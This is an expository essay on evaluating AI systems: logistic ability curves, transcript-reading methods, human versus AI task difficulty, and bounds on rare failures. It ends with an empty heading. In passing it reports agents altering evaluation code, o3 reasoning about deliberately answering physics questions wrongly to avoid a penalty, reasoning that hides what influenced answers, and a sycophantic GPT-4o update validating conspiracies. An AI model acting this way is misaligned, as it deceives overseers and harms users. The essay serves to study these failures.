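A tendency such as caution can be too strong as well as too weak. A falling curve does not fit such behaviour, because in the logistic formula more ability is never a handicap. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues give the example of a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. On average these are worth $10, $15 and $5, so the middle option is best. A reckless system will choose the last and an overcautious one the first. The researchers multiply a rising logistic curve by a falling one, which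 gives a hill with its peak over the ideal range. They report that tendencies measured on one benchmark predicted behaviour on tasks held back from it, and that tendencies and abilities together predicted results better than either alone.

Finally, an analyst can fit curves but publish only each model's estimated ability, which reduces the curve to a single score. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, does this with its Epoch Capabilities Index. It applies item response theory to whole benchmarks, estimating a difficulty and a slope for each benchmark and an ability for each model. The index is this ability estimate, on a scale with arbitrary units. It can compare models that were not tested on the same benchmarks, which a plain mean can't do fairly. Because the estimates are made jointly, an old model's score can shift even though the model hasn't changed. OpenAI's o1,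 for example, has a score of 142.3 in one of Epoch's tables and 142.7 in a later one.

Epoch's *GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) puts Astra at 167 on the index. GPT-5, released a year earlier, has 150. The effect of this 17-point gap on scores depends on the benchmark. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 160 and a slope of 0.1 per point, GPT-5 would score 27% and Astra 67%. If the slope were 0.3, they would score 5% and 89%. A reader needs the benchmarks' difficulties and slopes, as well as the index, to know what Astra can do that GPT-5 could not.

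## The case for reading what the system did

Averages, extremes and curves are all calculated from a score for each run, so they can't recover anything the scoring left out. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2026) notes that a web agent scores zero whether it declines to answer or leaks a user's credit card details. Anyone who reads the two transcripts can tell these failures apart, and can usually find the step where the run went wrong and what else the agent changed.

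Passing scores hide differences too. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that software maintainers would reject half of the repairs that pass SWE-Bench's automated checks.

### What the scores leave out

Kirgis and colleagues read hundreds of agent transcripts from prominent benchmarks and leaderboards, grouped the problems by theme, and compared the groups with reports from AISI, METR and other testing organisations. They found three weak points in the reasoning that leads from a score to a decision. The score may not reflect the agent's ability, for example because the agent found the answers online or lacked a tool it needed. The ability may not carry over to real work. And a capable agent may do harm that the score doesn't measure, like the customer service agents that charged or refunded more than double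 the correct amount.

Kirgis and colleagues argue that even a better test couldn't be relied on to catch such things automatically, because designers can't foresee every shortcut and agents have already altered evaluation code in ways nobody expected. This is convincing, but reading and scoring complement each other more than they compete, since the designer can often write an automatic check for a shortcut once a reader has found it.

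Reading can also reveal behaviour that nobody had thought to measure, which an average over existing test items can't do. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and users posted conversations in which it validated conspiracy theories or encouraged people to stop taking their medication. OpenAI withdrew the update about a week later. Dai, Raji and colleagues (2026) point out in *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* that OpenAI had not identified the problem beforehand, partly because it is hard to anticipate all the ways people use a chatbot.

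### From an oddity to a count: the Reversal Curse

A strange answer can also prompt an experiment. Burden and colleagues describe how researchers in the exploratory paradigm form a hypothesis, often from an anecdote, and then design tasks that rule out other explanations. One of their standard examples is *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2024). GPT-4 could name the actor Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, but it failed when asked who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is.

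A single failure of this kind might be bad luck, so Berglund and colleagues measured how often it happens. They asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it identified the parent 79% of the time. This gave them 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave GPT-4 the parent's name in each pair and asked for the child, it was right only 33% of the time.

These counts rule out bad luck, but the model may have seen fewer examples of questions that start from the mother's name, since the web probably contains far more text about Tom Cruise than about her. To control what text the models had seen, the researchers trained them further on invented facts about invented people. When the training text put the description before the name, a version of GPT-3 gave the right name for about 97% of descriptions but almost never gave the right description for a name. When the text put the name first,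 the model gave the right description for about half the names and the right name for none of the descriptions.

The tested claim concerns facts that a model learns from its training text. It is narrower than the anecdote might suggest, because models can usually reverse a fact that is in the prompt. Burden and colleagues see this narrowness as a general limit of exploratory work. Each study tests a small hypothesis with tasks made for it, and the findings are hard to combine into an account of how a system behaves overall.

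### A procedure for reading transcripts

Evaluators more often want to know what tends to go wrong across many runs. They first choose transcripts by a rule fixed in advance, such as a random draw within each type of task. The sample should include successes. *How to Interpret Agent Behavior* (2026), for example, covers 32 runs of a coding agent, half of which solved the task.

Suppose an agent succeeds in 800 of 1,000 runs, and a reader draws 50 successes and 50 failures at random. The agent skipped its final check in 10 of the successes and 30 of the failures. Someone who read only the failures would learn that 60% of them lacked the check, but without knowing that the figure for successes is 20%, they would have no reason to suspect the skipped check in particular. Weighting each group by its share of the runs gives an estimated overall skip rate of 0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 60%, or 28%. The unweighted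 rate in the sample is 40%, which is too high because failures make up half the sample but only a fifth of the runs.

The next step is to build categories from the cases. Social scientists do this with a method called grounded theory, which *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) divides into three stages. In open coding, the reader attaches a short label to each notable event in a transcript. In axial coding, the reader groups labels from many transcripts into categories and looks for links between them, such as cause and consequence. In theoretical coding, the reader combines the categories into one account of what happens. Throughout, the reader compares new cases with the existing categories and merges or splits the categories where necessary.

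The reader stops at *saturation*, when new transcripts no longer produce new categories. More transcripts of the same kind would then probably add little, but a different kind of task, or a failure too rare to have appeared yet, could still require a new category.

Each category then needs a written definition with examples, and there should be a way to record cases that fit no category. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) used a language model to sort failures, with instructions to mark a case as unmapped if it did not clearly match any label. Without that option, new kinds of cases are counted under the existing categories.

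### Measuring agreement between readers

At least two people should then apply the categories to the same transcripts without consulting each other. The share of transcripts on which they agree is easy to calculate but can mislead, because two readers who rarely use a category will agree on most transcripts by chance. *Cohen's kappa* corrects for this:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if each reader had assigned labels at random at their own usual rate. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Fleiss' kappa is a similar measure for three or more readers.

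In an invented example, two readers examine 100 transcripts for two kinds of behaviour. Each marks 30 transcripts for the first kind and 6 for the second.

| Behaviour | Both say yes | Both say no | Only one says yes | p_o | p_e | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipped the final check | 20 | 60 | 20 | 80% | 58% | 0.52 |
| Misled the user | 2 | 90 | 8 | 92% | 89% | 0.29 |

For the first row, p_e is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7, or 58%. The readers agree more often about misleading the user, but nearly all of that agreement is on transcripts where neither saw any. They agree on only two of the ten transcripts that either of them marked, which is why κ is so low. Reporting only the 92% would make the category look much more reliable than it is.

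Readers can settle the remaining disagreements by discussion, but they should calculate κ first, since discussion removes the disagreement that κ measures. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts marked each label as certain or uncertain, then met to agree on the uncertain ones.

Counts don't mean much until then, and they need error bars like any other average. If 30 of 50 sampled failed runs lack a final check, the 95% interval for the share among all failed runs is about 46% to 74%.

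### Fourteen ways for a team of agents to fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, applied this procedure to systems in which several language-model agents divide a task, for example one writing code and another reviewing it. Six experts coded 150 transcripts using grounded theory. To test the resulting definitions, three annotators labelled three rounds of five transcripts, discussing their disagreements between rounds. Their agreement in the final rounds was κ = 0.88.

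The taxonomy has 14 failure modes in three groups: flaws in the system's design, breakdowns between agents, and inadequate checking of the result. Cemri and colleagues then had a language model label 1,642 transcripts from seven frameworks, software kits for building such systems. The most common failure was repeating steps already completed, which made up 15.7% of recorded failures. In another 13.2%, an agent's action did not match the reasoning it had just written.

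The κ of 0.88 is high, but it comes from a handful of transcripts and from readers who had been refining the definitions together. A later paper, *Repair or Resample?* (2026), gives a better idea of what other teams can expect. It condensed the taxonomy to its four most common patterns and trained three annotators with software engineering backgrounds on labelled examples. When they independently chose the main category for each failure, Fleiss' κ was 0.62. Readers can apparently locate a failure more consistently than they can classify it. For the type of event at which someone could first have intervened, κ was 0.81, and all three annotators picked the same event in 74% of cases.

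*Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises a different objection, that developers can't tell from a system's design which of the 14 failures it is most likely to have. This is a fair account of a taxonomy's limits, because each failure's share depends on the frameworks, models and tasks that supplied the transcripts. A developer with another system would have to read that system's transcripts to learn its weak points.

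### Six questions about 1,634 transcripts

Kapoor and colleagues worked on a larger scale and started from questions they had written beforehand. They ran nine models on nine benchmarks, for 21,730 runs, and saved every transcript. They searched 1,634 of the transcripts with Docent, a program that uses a language model to find behaviour the user describes. These 1,634 came from 36 combinations of model and harness on three benchmarks: AssistantBench (research on the web), SciCode (scientific programming) and CORE-Bench (reproducing the results of published papers).

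The researchers wrote six descriptions, covering violated instructions, failed tool calls, recovery from errors, attempts to verify a result, obstacles in the test environment, and shortcuts. On AssistantBench and CORE-Bench, the final answer broke an explicit instruction in more than 60% of failed tasks. Agents met at least one obstacle, such as a crashing browser or a missing file, in roughly 40% of failed tasks. These findings are more useful than the failure rate for improving an agent, because a missing file needs a different fix from a misread instruction.

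Interpreting the failed runs required reading the successful ones too. On SciCode and CORE-Bench, almost every run included at least one failed tool call, whether or not the agent solved the task. A reader who looked only at the failures might well have blamed tool errors for them. Recovering from errors was a better predictor of success, since agents that corrected an error partway through were 1.5 to 4 times as likely to succeed. Agents that took explicit steps to verify their results were between 13% and 87% more likely to succeed.

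Neither figure shows how much an agent would gain from being told to check its work, because tasks with results that are easy to verify may also be easier to solve. A developer could measure the gain by running the same agent on the same tasks with and without that instruction.

The search also turned up events that few people would have thought to score. Agents booked flights with the wrong credit card, and in eight cases an agent found the answers to AssistantBench online instead of doing the research. (Kapoor and colleagues also excluded the results of one harness after the transcripts revealed that it contained examples from the test.)

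### Striking cases and doubtful readings

Vivid cases attract attention whether or not they are common. Dai and colleagues note that the ChatGPT problem was ideal for social media because it seemed to affect everyone and was easy to illustrate with funny or alarming screenshots. A dull fault that affects few users might never be noticed. Posts, like accident reports, also don't show how often the system fails. Researchers choosing examples for a paper face the same temptation to favour vivid cases, and the simplest safeguard is to print each example with the number of similar cases in the sample.

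Random sampling is not always the right rule. Kirgis and colleagues argue that the burden of proof depends on the purpose of the analysis. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, and a reader looking for such cases should search wherever a deletion seems likely, because the main risk is missing one. A claim about how often agents delete databases needs a sample drawn by rule.

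Readers also agree less on some categories than on others. For *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), three experts independently labelled 50 of 800 transcripts from agents that carry out research projects. They agreed more on visible contradictions, such as code that did not match the agent's report, than on the quality of the agent's thinking. The paper therefore treats its findings about depth and adaptability as less certain. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), on agents that solve puzzles together, reports a Fleiss' κ of only 0.40 among experts for the dimension it calls grounding, which covers failures such as giving a partner a wrong count without confirming it. An overall κ can hide categories with low agreement, just as an average score can hide items with low scores, so readers need the value for each category.

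An agent's account of its own reasons is the least reliable evidence in a transcript. Kirgis and colleagues quote a passage in which OpenAI's o3 reasons that it should deliberately answer physics questions wrongly because scoring too well would bring a penalty. That passage is a good reason to investigate, and no score would have revealed it, but the written reasoning may leave out what actually influenced the model.

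In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) tested whether models' written reasoning mentions what influenced their answers. They added hints about the answer to multiple-choice questions. When a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39%. These percentages may not apply to current agents, because both models are now old and a model may have more need to write down its reasoning during long agent tasks. They are still a good reason not to accept a model's explanation without other evidence.

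Records of an agent's actions are more dependable than what the agent writes about them. *AgentSpy* (2026) logs an agent's system calls, which are requests to the operating system to do things like open a file, contact another computer or start another program. It turns the log into a graph by fixed rules, so the same log always gives the same graph and nobody has to interpret it. The graph shows what the agent did, but not why. To find out what caused an action, an experimenter has to change the suspected cause and run the agent again, much as Berglund and colleagues changed the order of names and descriptions.

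### Language models as readers

Large evaluations produce more transcripts than people can read, so most of the recent studies use a language model to read the bulk of them. The model's labels are only as reliable as their measured agreement with human labels.

| Study | What the model had to do | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| Cemri and colleagues | Label 14 failure modes, with worked examples | κ = 0.77 |
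| Cemri and colleagues | The same, without examples | κ = 0.58 |
| Lu and colleagues | Build its own list of categories | Covered 74% to 91% of the human failure modes |
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | Name the agent responsible for a failure | 53.5% correct with the best method |
| *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* | Name the decisive step | 14.2% correct with the best method |

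Given examples, the model that Cemri and colleagues used to label transcripts came fairly close to the level of agreement among their annotators. Without examples, its labels were 89% accurate, but its κ was only 0.58. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced about 74% agreement. Chance agreement is that high because most of the 14 failures are absent from most transcripts.

The results for *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* are much worse. Finding one decisive step among many is harder than ticking items on a list, and the models date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do much better, but an evaluator should compare a model's answers with people's before relying on it for this.

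Lu and colleagues used language models for the whole grounded-theory procedure. One model labelled events, one formed categories, one combined them into an account and one managed the list. On three sets of transcripts that experts had already analysed, the models' categories covered most of the human ones. They covered a smaller share of the experts' explanations for individual runs, from 58% on GAIA, a test of general assistants, to 88% on WebShop, a simulated online shop. The models also produced categories that the experts did not have, such as agents announcing a change of plan and never carrying it out.

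That category seems useful, but on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, 40% of the models' categories had no human counterpart, and some of these may be spurious. The check was also not fully independent, because GPT-5 judged whether categories produced by GPT-5-mini, a smaller model in the same family, matched the human ones. Repeated analyses of separate samples gave similar lists, which is evidence that the method is stable, but it could still be making the same mistakes each time.

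Different models can also read the same run differently. *MAESTRO* (2026) gave three additional models the same answers and definitions of failure, and they disagreed about the detailed causes. An evaluator who uses only one model to read runs will not see this disagreement.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) has one of the more careful procedures. Two rounds of human annotation supplied the reference labels, and a failure counted if it appeared in either round. The researchers then revised their instructions to the model 14 times to bring its labels closer to the human ones. The model had to cite a passage for each failure it reported, so a person can check the label without reading the whole transcript. Instructions revised repeatedly to fit one set of human labels may fit the next set less well, so the final agreement between model and human labels should be measured on transcripts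 that weren't used in the revisions.

Citations help people to find false alarms but not omissions. Kapoor and colleagues had people examine a sample of the transcripts that Docent had flagged, which measures *precision*, the share of flags that are correct. It does not measure *recall*, the share of real cases that the model flagged. An estimate of the true number of cases needs both:

true cases = flagged cases × precision / recall

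Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 transcripts, and people read those and confirm 90. If they also read 100 of the 900 unflagged transcripts, chosen at random, and find 5 more cases, the model has probably missed about 45. That puts the estimated total at 135 and recall at 67%. Because this estimate rests on only five cases, the number missed could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 100. If people had checked only the flagged transcripts, they would have reported 90 cases without knowing that the total might be twice as high.

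## Whether tasks that are hard for people are hard for AI systems

A characteristic curve helps a user only if tasks further along its horizontal axis are harder for the system. Most available axes measure difficulty for people, using an expert's judgement, the number of people who can do the task, or the time it takes them. Researchers disagree about whether those measures also work for AI. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales*, argue that people and AI systems tend to fail at the same tasks, provided the evaluator finds a good measure of difficulty. *Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026), a meta-analysis of language models that mark short written answers, concludes that the two kinds of difficulty are "not interchangeable". The questions that human markers disagreed on were not reliably the ones that the models marked badly.

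Disagreement between markers is only an indirect sign of difficulty. Direct comparisons usually find some overlap between what is hard for people and what is hard for AI systems. *HUME* (2025) compared the scores of people and language models on 19 combinations of task and language and found a rank correlation of 0.52. *Comparing Human and Language Models Sentence Processing Difficulties on Complex Structures* (2025) reports that sentence structures that confuse people are also hard for language models, though not necessarily in the same way. The dispute is therefore about whether the overlap is large enough to predict how well a system will do a particular job.

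### Five ways to order tasks

| Axis | Where a task's position comes from | What a user can predict before running the system |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | A specialist's judgement of how hard the task is | Whether success is more likely than on a task with another label |
| Human success rate | The share of people who complete the task | The chance of success, if enough people have tried the task |
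| Human working time | The time that skilled people take | The chance of success, if the user can time or estimate the job |
| Rated demands | Written rubrics, which a person or a language model applies | The chance of success and the likely reason for a failure |
| Difficulty from AI results | How often other AI systems succeed | The chance of success, but only on tasks that other systems have attempted |

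Each measure of how hard a task is for people fails for some tasks. Almost nobody in the general population can answer a graduate chemistry question, so the public's success rate can't separate the easier questions from the harder ones. Working time can't be measured for a task that nobody finishes.

### The labels on GPQA-Diamond

In NIST's analysis of GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the question writers' difficulty labels were a poor guide to which questions a language model was more likely to get wrong. The writers had labelled their questions as hard undergraduate, hard graduate or expert level. NIST estimated the questions' difficulty from the results of 22 language models, and the median was almost the same for all three groups. The groups differed mainly in spread, which was widest for the undergraduate questions and narrowest for the expert ones.

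NIST's two possible explanations are that people and language models find different questions hard, or that the labels are wrong even about people. The comparison can't distinguish between these explanations because it checks the labels only against AI results, not against people's results. If the labels are wrong about people, the finding gives no reason to reject human success rates or working times as measures of difficulty.

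The labels also cover a narrow range, since the lowest one is already "undergrad - hard". A measure can order tasks well from trivial to expert level and still fail to order the tasks near the top.

### Errors on easy tasks

Even an axis that orders tasks correctly may not show a user where a system is safe to use. In *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues (2024) tested 32 models from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families on additions, anagrams, questions about cities, science questions and text-editing tasks. They chose a measure of difficulty for each type of task, such as the number of carries in a sum or letters in an anagram. They then used a survey to convert each measure to a common scale from 0 to 100, the percentage of people the participants expected to fail.

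The models succeeded less often on items that were harder for people, but they also failed at very easy items. No LLaMA model reached 60% success even at the easiest level, and GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly at medium and hard items. The researchers describe models that could add 50-digit numbers but might fail at "Add 3913 and 92", then succeed when the user typed the same sum with a plus sign. Only GPT-4's answers to science questions of low to medium difficulty were nearly free of errors.

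A logistic curve can't represent this pattern, because its formula makes the success rate approach 100% as tasks get easier. If a system's success rate levels off at 90%, the fitted curve will overestimate it on the easiest tasks, which are the ones people are most likely to hand over without checking.

The newest model in that study dates from 2023, and the researchers left out reasoning models and models with tools. *The Shared Word* (van Noord and Voors, 2026) provides a more recent comparison, using Dutch puzzles in which three clues point to one word. The clues for *advocaat*, for example, describe a football coach, an alcoholic drink and a profession. Three people attempted each of 200 puzzles. The table gives the success rates of three models: Gemma 3 27B, which did best of the models with downloadable weights, GPT-4.1 from April 2025, and GPT-5.6 Sol from July 2026 at its highest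 reasoning setting.

| People who solved the puzzle | Puzzles | Gemma 3 27B | GPT-4.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of three | 43 | 21.3% | 31.4% | 72.5% |
| One | 47 | 33.3% | 50.0% | 90.4% |
| Two | 53 | 41.5% | 68.6% | 93.4% |
| All three | 57 | 55.8% | 78.9% | 95.3% |

Puzzles that were harder for people were harder for all three models. For both GPT-4.1 and Sol, the odds of solving a puzzle (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are about eight times as high in the bottom row as in the top row. By this measure, human difficulty matters about as much for Sol as for GPT-4.1. The gap in success rates between the two rows is smaller for Sol (23 points, compared with 48 for GPT-4.1) because Sol's success rates are close to 100%.

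Sol still missed nearly 5% of the puzzles that everyone solved. It also solved most of the puzzles that no person solved, so human failure is a poor predictor that a strong model will fail. However, three attempts are a crude measure of difficulty. If half of all people can solve a puzzle, there is a one in eight chance that three people will all fail it, so some of the 43 that no person solved are probably not very hard.

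### How well human working time predicts success

METR's software tasks provide the best evidence that tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI systems. In *BRIDGE*, a linear fit on the logarithm of human working time explained 81% of the variation in difficulty estimated from AI results (R² = 0.81). Nguyen and Fithian, who used a different statistical model, also found that working time was a strong predictor on these tasks.

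The 81% depends heavily on the wide range of the tasks, which take from less than a minute to many hours. Suppose a firm's jobs vary only a third as much in the logarithm of working time, while the line and the scatter around it stay the same. The variance that working time explains falls to a ninth, from 0.81 to 0.09, and the unexplained variance remains 0.19. Working time then accounts for 0.09 / 0.28, or 32%, of the variation among the firm's jobs. The firm could still use working time to tell a ten-minute job from a ten-hour one, but would learn much less from it about two jobs that each take an afternoon. The narrow range of GPQA-Diamond may have weakened its labels in the same way.

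The relation is also weaker on a more mixed collection of tasks. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) combined results from 17 agent benchmarks, including coding, web navigation, mathematics and cybersecurity. For the 1,676 tasks with a human time, the correlation between that time and the difficulty estimated from AI results was 0.42, compared with 0.90 (the square root of 0.81) for METR's tasks.

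Part of the drop may come from poor measurement. The difficulty estimates use an average of only 1.2 runs per agent and task, and benchmarks record human time in different ways. SWE-Bench-Verified gives broad time bands, while Cybench, a set of security challenges, gives the time of the first solution. Better timings might raise the correlation. But few firms time their jobs as carefully as METR times its tasks, so 0.42 is probably closer to what an ordinary user can expect.

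### Several scales instead of one

Advocates of rated demands accept that one human scale leaves much unexplained, but argue that several scales can explain more. If as few people can recall an obscure fact as can solve a long logic puzzle, a scale of human success gives the two tasks the same difficulty. But a system with wide knowledge and weak logic will find the first easy and the second hard.

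A task can get harder for an AI system without requiring harder reasoning. Zhou and colleagues, who built ADeLe's 18 scales, give the example of an exercise with ten simple additions that counts as correct only if every answer is right. It needs the same level of quantitative reasoning as one addition, but a system that gets each sum right 95% of the time will get all ten right only about 60% of the time. ADeLe records this difficulty on a separate scale for volume. Another scale rates how unusual an item is, because a model may have memorised the answer to a common one, however hard it is for people.

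This is a good reply in principle, but an evaluator with 18 scales can nearly always find one that explains a failure afterwards. The scales are therefore useful only if they predict results, and on unfamiliar benchmarks ADeLe did so modestly better than a single difficulty rating.

The ratings also depend on which language model applies the rubrics. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) asked models to rate the difficulty of questions from a large reading and writing test. GPT-4.1's ratings agreed best with the levels derived from test data (weighted kappa 0.578), while the newer GPT 5.4 tended to underestimate difficulty. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (2025) found that larger models' difficulty estimates converged, but on values that differed from students' actual results, partly because the models could not set aside their own knowledge.

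Both studies asked for ratings of overall difficulty, which are vaguer than ratings under ADeLe's rubrics. GPT-4o's ratings under those rubrics agreed closely with people's, but a stronger model might rate the same items lower. An evaluator who wants the axis to stay fixed has to keep the same rater as well as the same rubrics.

### Calibrating the scales to people

ADeLe's designers intended each step up a scale to make success about ten times rarer among people. Romero and colleagues, who include several of those designers, checked this with items from five sources that publish human success rates, among them the international school surveys PISA and TIMSS. The people who take such tests are not a fair sample of humanity. The researchers therefore gave a language model each item, a description of the people who took it and their success rate, and asked it to estimate the rate for the world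 population. They then converted the estimate to a level:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the estimated share of the world population that would succeed, and B is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each level (10 in the original scales). The table gives the fitted values and what they imply for two steps up the scale.

| Scale | Fitted B | How much rarer success is at level 3 than at level 1 |
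|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1,000 times |
| Attention | 17 | About 290 times |
| Metacognition (judging one's own knowledge and reasoning) | 6.7 | About 45 times |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 26 times |
| Comprehension; spatial reasoning | About 1 | Hardly at all |

Level 3 therefore means very different things on different scales, so readers need the conversion to compare a system's abilities across its profile. The values near 1 are more worrying, because they suggest that the rated levels barely track how hard these items are for people. On the scale for understanding other minds, items with higher ratings even turned out to be easier, although the researchers had few items at the upper levels.

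The world estimates are uncertain. To test the method, Romero and colleagues asked language models to infer the success rate of a whole sample from that of a subgroup, such as the younger participants. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning tests, the models were wrong by 3 to 4 percentage points on average, compared with about 7 points for using the subgroup's rate unchanged. On TIMSS, the adjustment made the figures worse. The models' estimates had a correlation of 0.5 to 0.7 with the true rates, compared with about 0.83 for the unadjusted subgroup rates. Estimating a rate for the whole world from a school survey is also a much bigger step than estimating a sample's rate from one of its subgroups.

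Romero and colleagues anticipate the objection that measuring AI on scales calibrated to people is circular. They compare it to measuring other objects with a unit of length based on the average human foot. The analogy justifies the choice of unit, which has to come from somewhere, but it doesn't show that the scale applies to AI. A table has length in the same sense as a foot does, whereas the dispute is over whether tasks have difficulty in the same sense for people and for AI.

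### Difficulty estimated from AI results

Item response theory avoids the problem by estimating difficulty from AI results alone, and the fit is usually excellent. Krsteski and Meyer applied its simplest form to 5,230 tasks and 497 agents and got an AUROC of 0.937, where 0.5 would be guessing. Critics can object that the fit is so good because the difficulties were calculated from the same results.

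An extreme case shows how large this effect can be. Suppose ten systems answer thousands of yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin. No question is harder than another, but some get more correct answers by luck. An analyst who ranks the questions by their number of correct answers, then uses that ranking to predict the same answers, gets an AUROC of about 0.68. The same ranking would get 0.50 on an eleventh system's answers. With 100 systems instead of ten, the inflated figure falls to about 0.56.

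AUROC also overstates the fit when the analyst pools many agents. Krsteski and Meyer assigned every task the same difficulty and still got an AUROC of 0.715, because strong agents succeed more often than weak ones. Task difficulty therefore contributed only about half of the improvement over guessing.

*Agent Psychometrics* (Ge, Kryvosheieva and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence on how much of the fit is circular. The researchers estimated task difficulties on SWE-Bench-Verified without the results of some combinations of model and harness, then predicted those results with an AUROC of 0.930. Including the missing results in the fit raised the AUROC only to 0.949, so very little of the fit was circular in this case. However, the first estimates had used results from each model and each harness in other combinations. *Benchmarking five large language models in medical genetics* also reports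 that models from different families gave identical wrong answers to the hardest questions. What is hard for one AI system is apparently a good guide to what is hard for another.

The more serious limit is that fitted difficulties don't predict how hard a new task will be. *CWE-bench* (2026), a test of agents on defensive security work, fitted an ability for each agent and a difficulty for each of 250 tasks. Every agent had attempted every task four times, so the fitted abilities put the agents in the same order as their average scores. The fit also placed 66 tasks above the strongest agent's ability, but it gives no way to tell whether a new task would also be above it.

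Researchers have tried to fill this gap by predicting difficulty from a task's content. *Reliable and Efficient Amortized Model-based Evaluation* (2025) did so for questions from 22 language benchmarks, to make testing cheaper. For agents' tasks, Krsteski and Meyer's best predictions had a rank correlation of 0.40 with estimated difficulty when the predictor had seen other tasks from the same benchmark. The correlation fell to 0.23 on unfamiliar benchmarks, which is too weak to rank a firm's jobs by difficulty with any confidence.

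### An experiment that could settle it

Researchers could settle the dispute by fixing an axis in advance and using it to predict individual results for new systems on new tasks. They would publish the rubrics, the rater and the rules for timing people. When a developer released a new system, the researchers would use old tasks to place it on the axis. Other people would then write new tasks, and the researchers would publish a probability of success for each before running the system.

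Ge and colleagues came close to this when they fitted their predictor to three coding benchmarks and used it to predict results on a fourth. The table gives the AUROC for two benchmarks left out of the fitting in this way. The middle column uses a language model's ratings of each task, and the last uses difficulties estimated from all the results, including the ones to be predicted.

| New benchmark | Model's average success rate only | Rated task features | Difficulty from the results themselves |
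|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Pro | 0.571 | 0.696 | 0.913 |
| GSO | 0.637 | 0.743 | 0.912 |

The ratings closed more than a third of the gap between the average and the best possible fit. But the method can't handle a model or harness that is missing from the earlier data. ADeLe's test on new benchmarks has a similar limitation, because each model's predictor was trained on that model's results on the rest of the battery. The rater also saw each task's reference solution and automated checks, which a user with a new job won't have. On new tasks from SWE-Bench-Verified, the AUROC fell from 0.845 to 0.786 when the rater saw only the problem statement.

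A full experiment would compare how well human working time, rated demands, a single difficulty rating and the system's average predict success on the same new tasks. The researchers should calculate the AUROC separately for each system, so that differences between strong and weak systems can't inflate it. The average would then score exactly 0.5, because it gives every task the same prediction. The test would also need to be large, since with 200 tasks, half of which the system solves, an AUROC of 0.70 has a standard error of about 0.04.

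If working time predicted the results as well as the 18 rated demands did, evaluators could use working time, the simpler axis. If the rated demands predicted them clearly better, the additional scales would be worth the extra effort. If no human axis did much better than 0.5 on the kind of work a user has in mind, a curve would forecast results on that work no better than the average would.

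## Whether a small test can reveal rare failures

A developer may test a chatbot on 1,000 requests, see no dangerous answer, and release it to people who send billions of requests a day. Some researchers think the clean result is hardly any evidence about the chatbot's worst behaviour in wide use. In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) similarly concluded that no feasible amount of test-driving could establish the safety of autonomous vehicles before release. Others think testers can estimate the tail, the rare and extreme end of a system's behaviour, if they measure more than passes and failures. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) tried to predict failures in up to 500,000 queries from tests of 1,000 or fewer.

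### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails with probability p on each use, and a tester makes n independent trials. The chance that every trial is clean is (1 − p)^n, which is pass^k for a system with a success rate of 1 − p. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

n · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the bound is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons of this rule in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, at a time when many were reporting keyhole operations with no complications. They recommended it for n above 30.

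If a system completes a thousand trials without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is at most 0.3%, which still allows about 3,000 failures in a million uses. Lowering that limit to one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Engineers would need three billion flight hours without a catastrophic error to show, with the same confidence, that an aircraft system meets the aviation target of one such error per billion hours.

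The bound is the highest failure rate that fits the test reasonably well, so it is a poor estimate of the actual rate. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that using it as a cautious estimate may backfire in later decisions, and recommends combining the test with whatever else is known. Suppose the previous version of the chatbot failed ten times in 100,000 similar uses. If the developer pools the two sets of results, the estimate is ten failures in 101,000 uses, or about 100 in a million instead of the bound's 3,000. But pooling can mislead, since the new model may have faults that the old one lacked. Starting from no information also requires a choice, because statisticians have several ways to represent ignorance. Two common ones give estimates of about 1,000 and 500 failures in a million.

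*Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that adding bounds together gives a total that is too pessimistic. If an agent's job has two steps and each has passed 1,000 trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on each step's failure rate is about 0.3%, and the two bounds add up to 0.6%. But if the combined failure rate were really 0.6%, there would be only a 0.25% chance of seeing no failures in either set of trials. The correct 95% bound for the whole job is still about 0.3%.

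### Driving without a fatal crash

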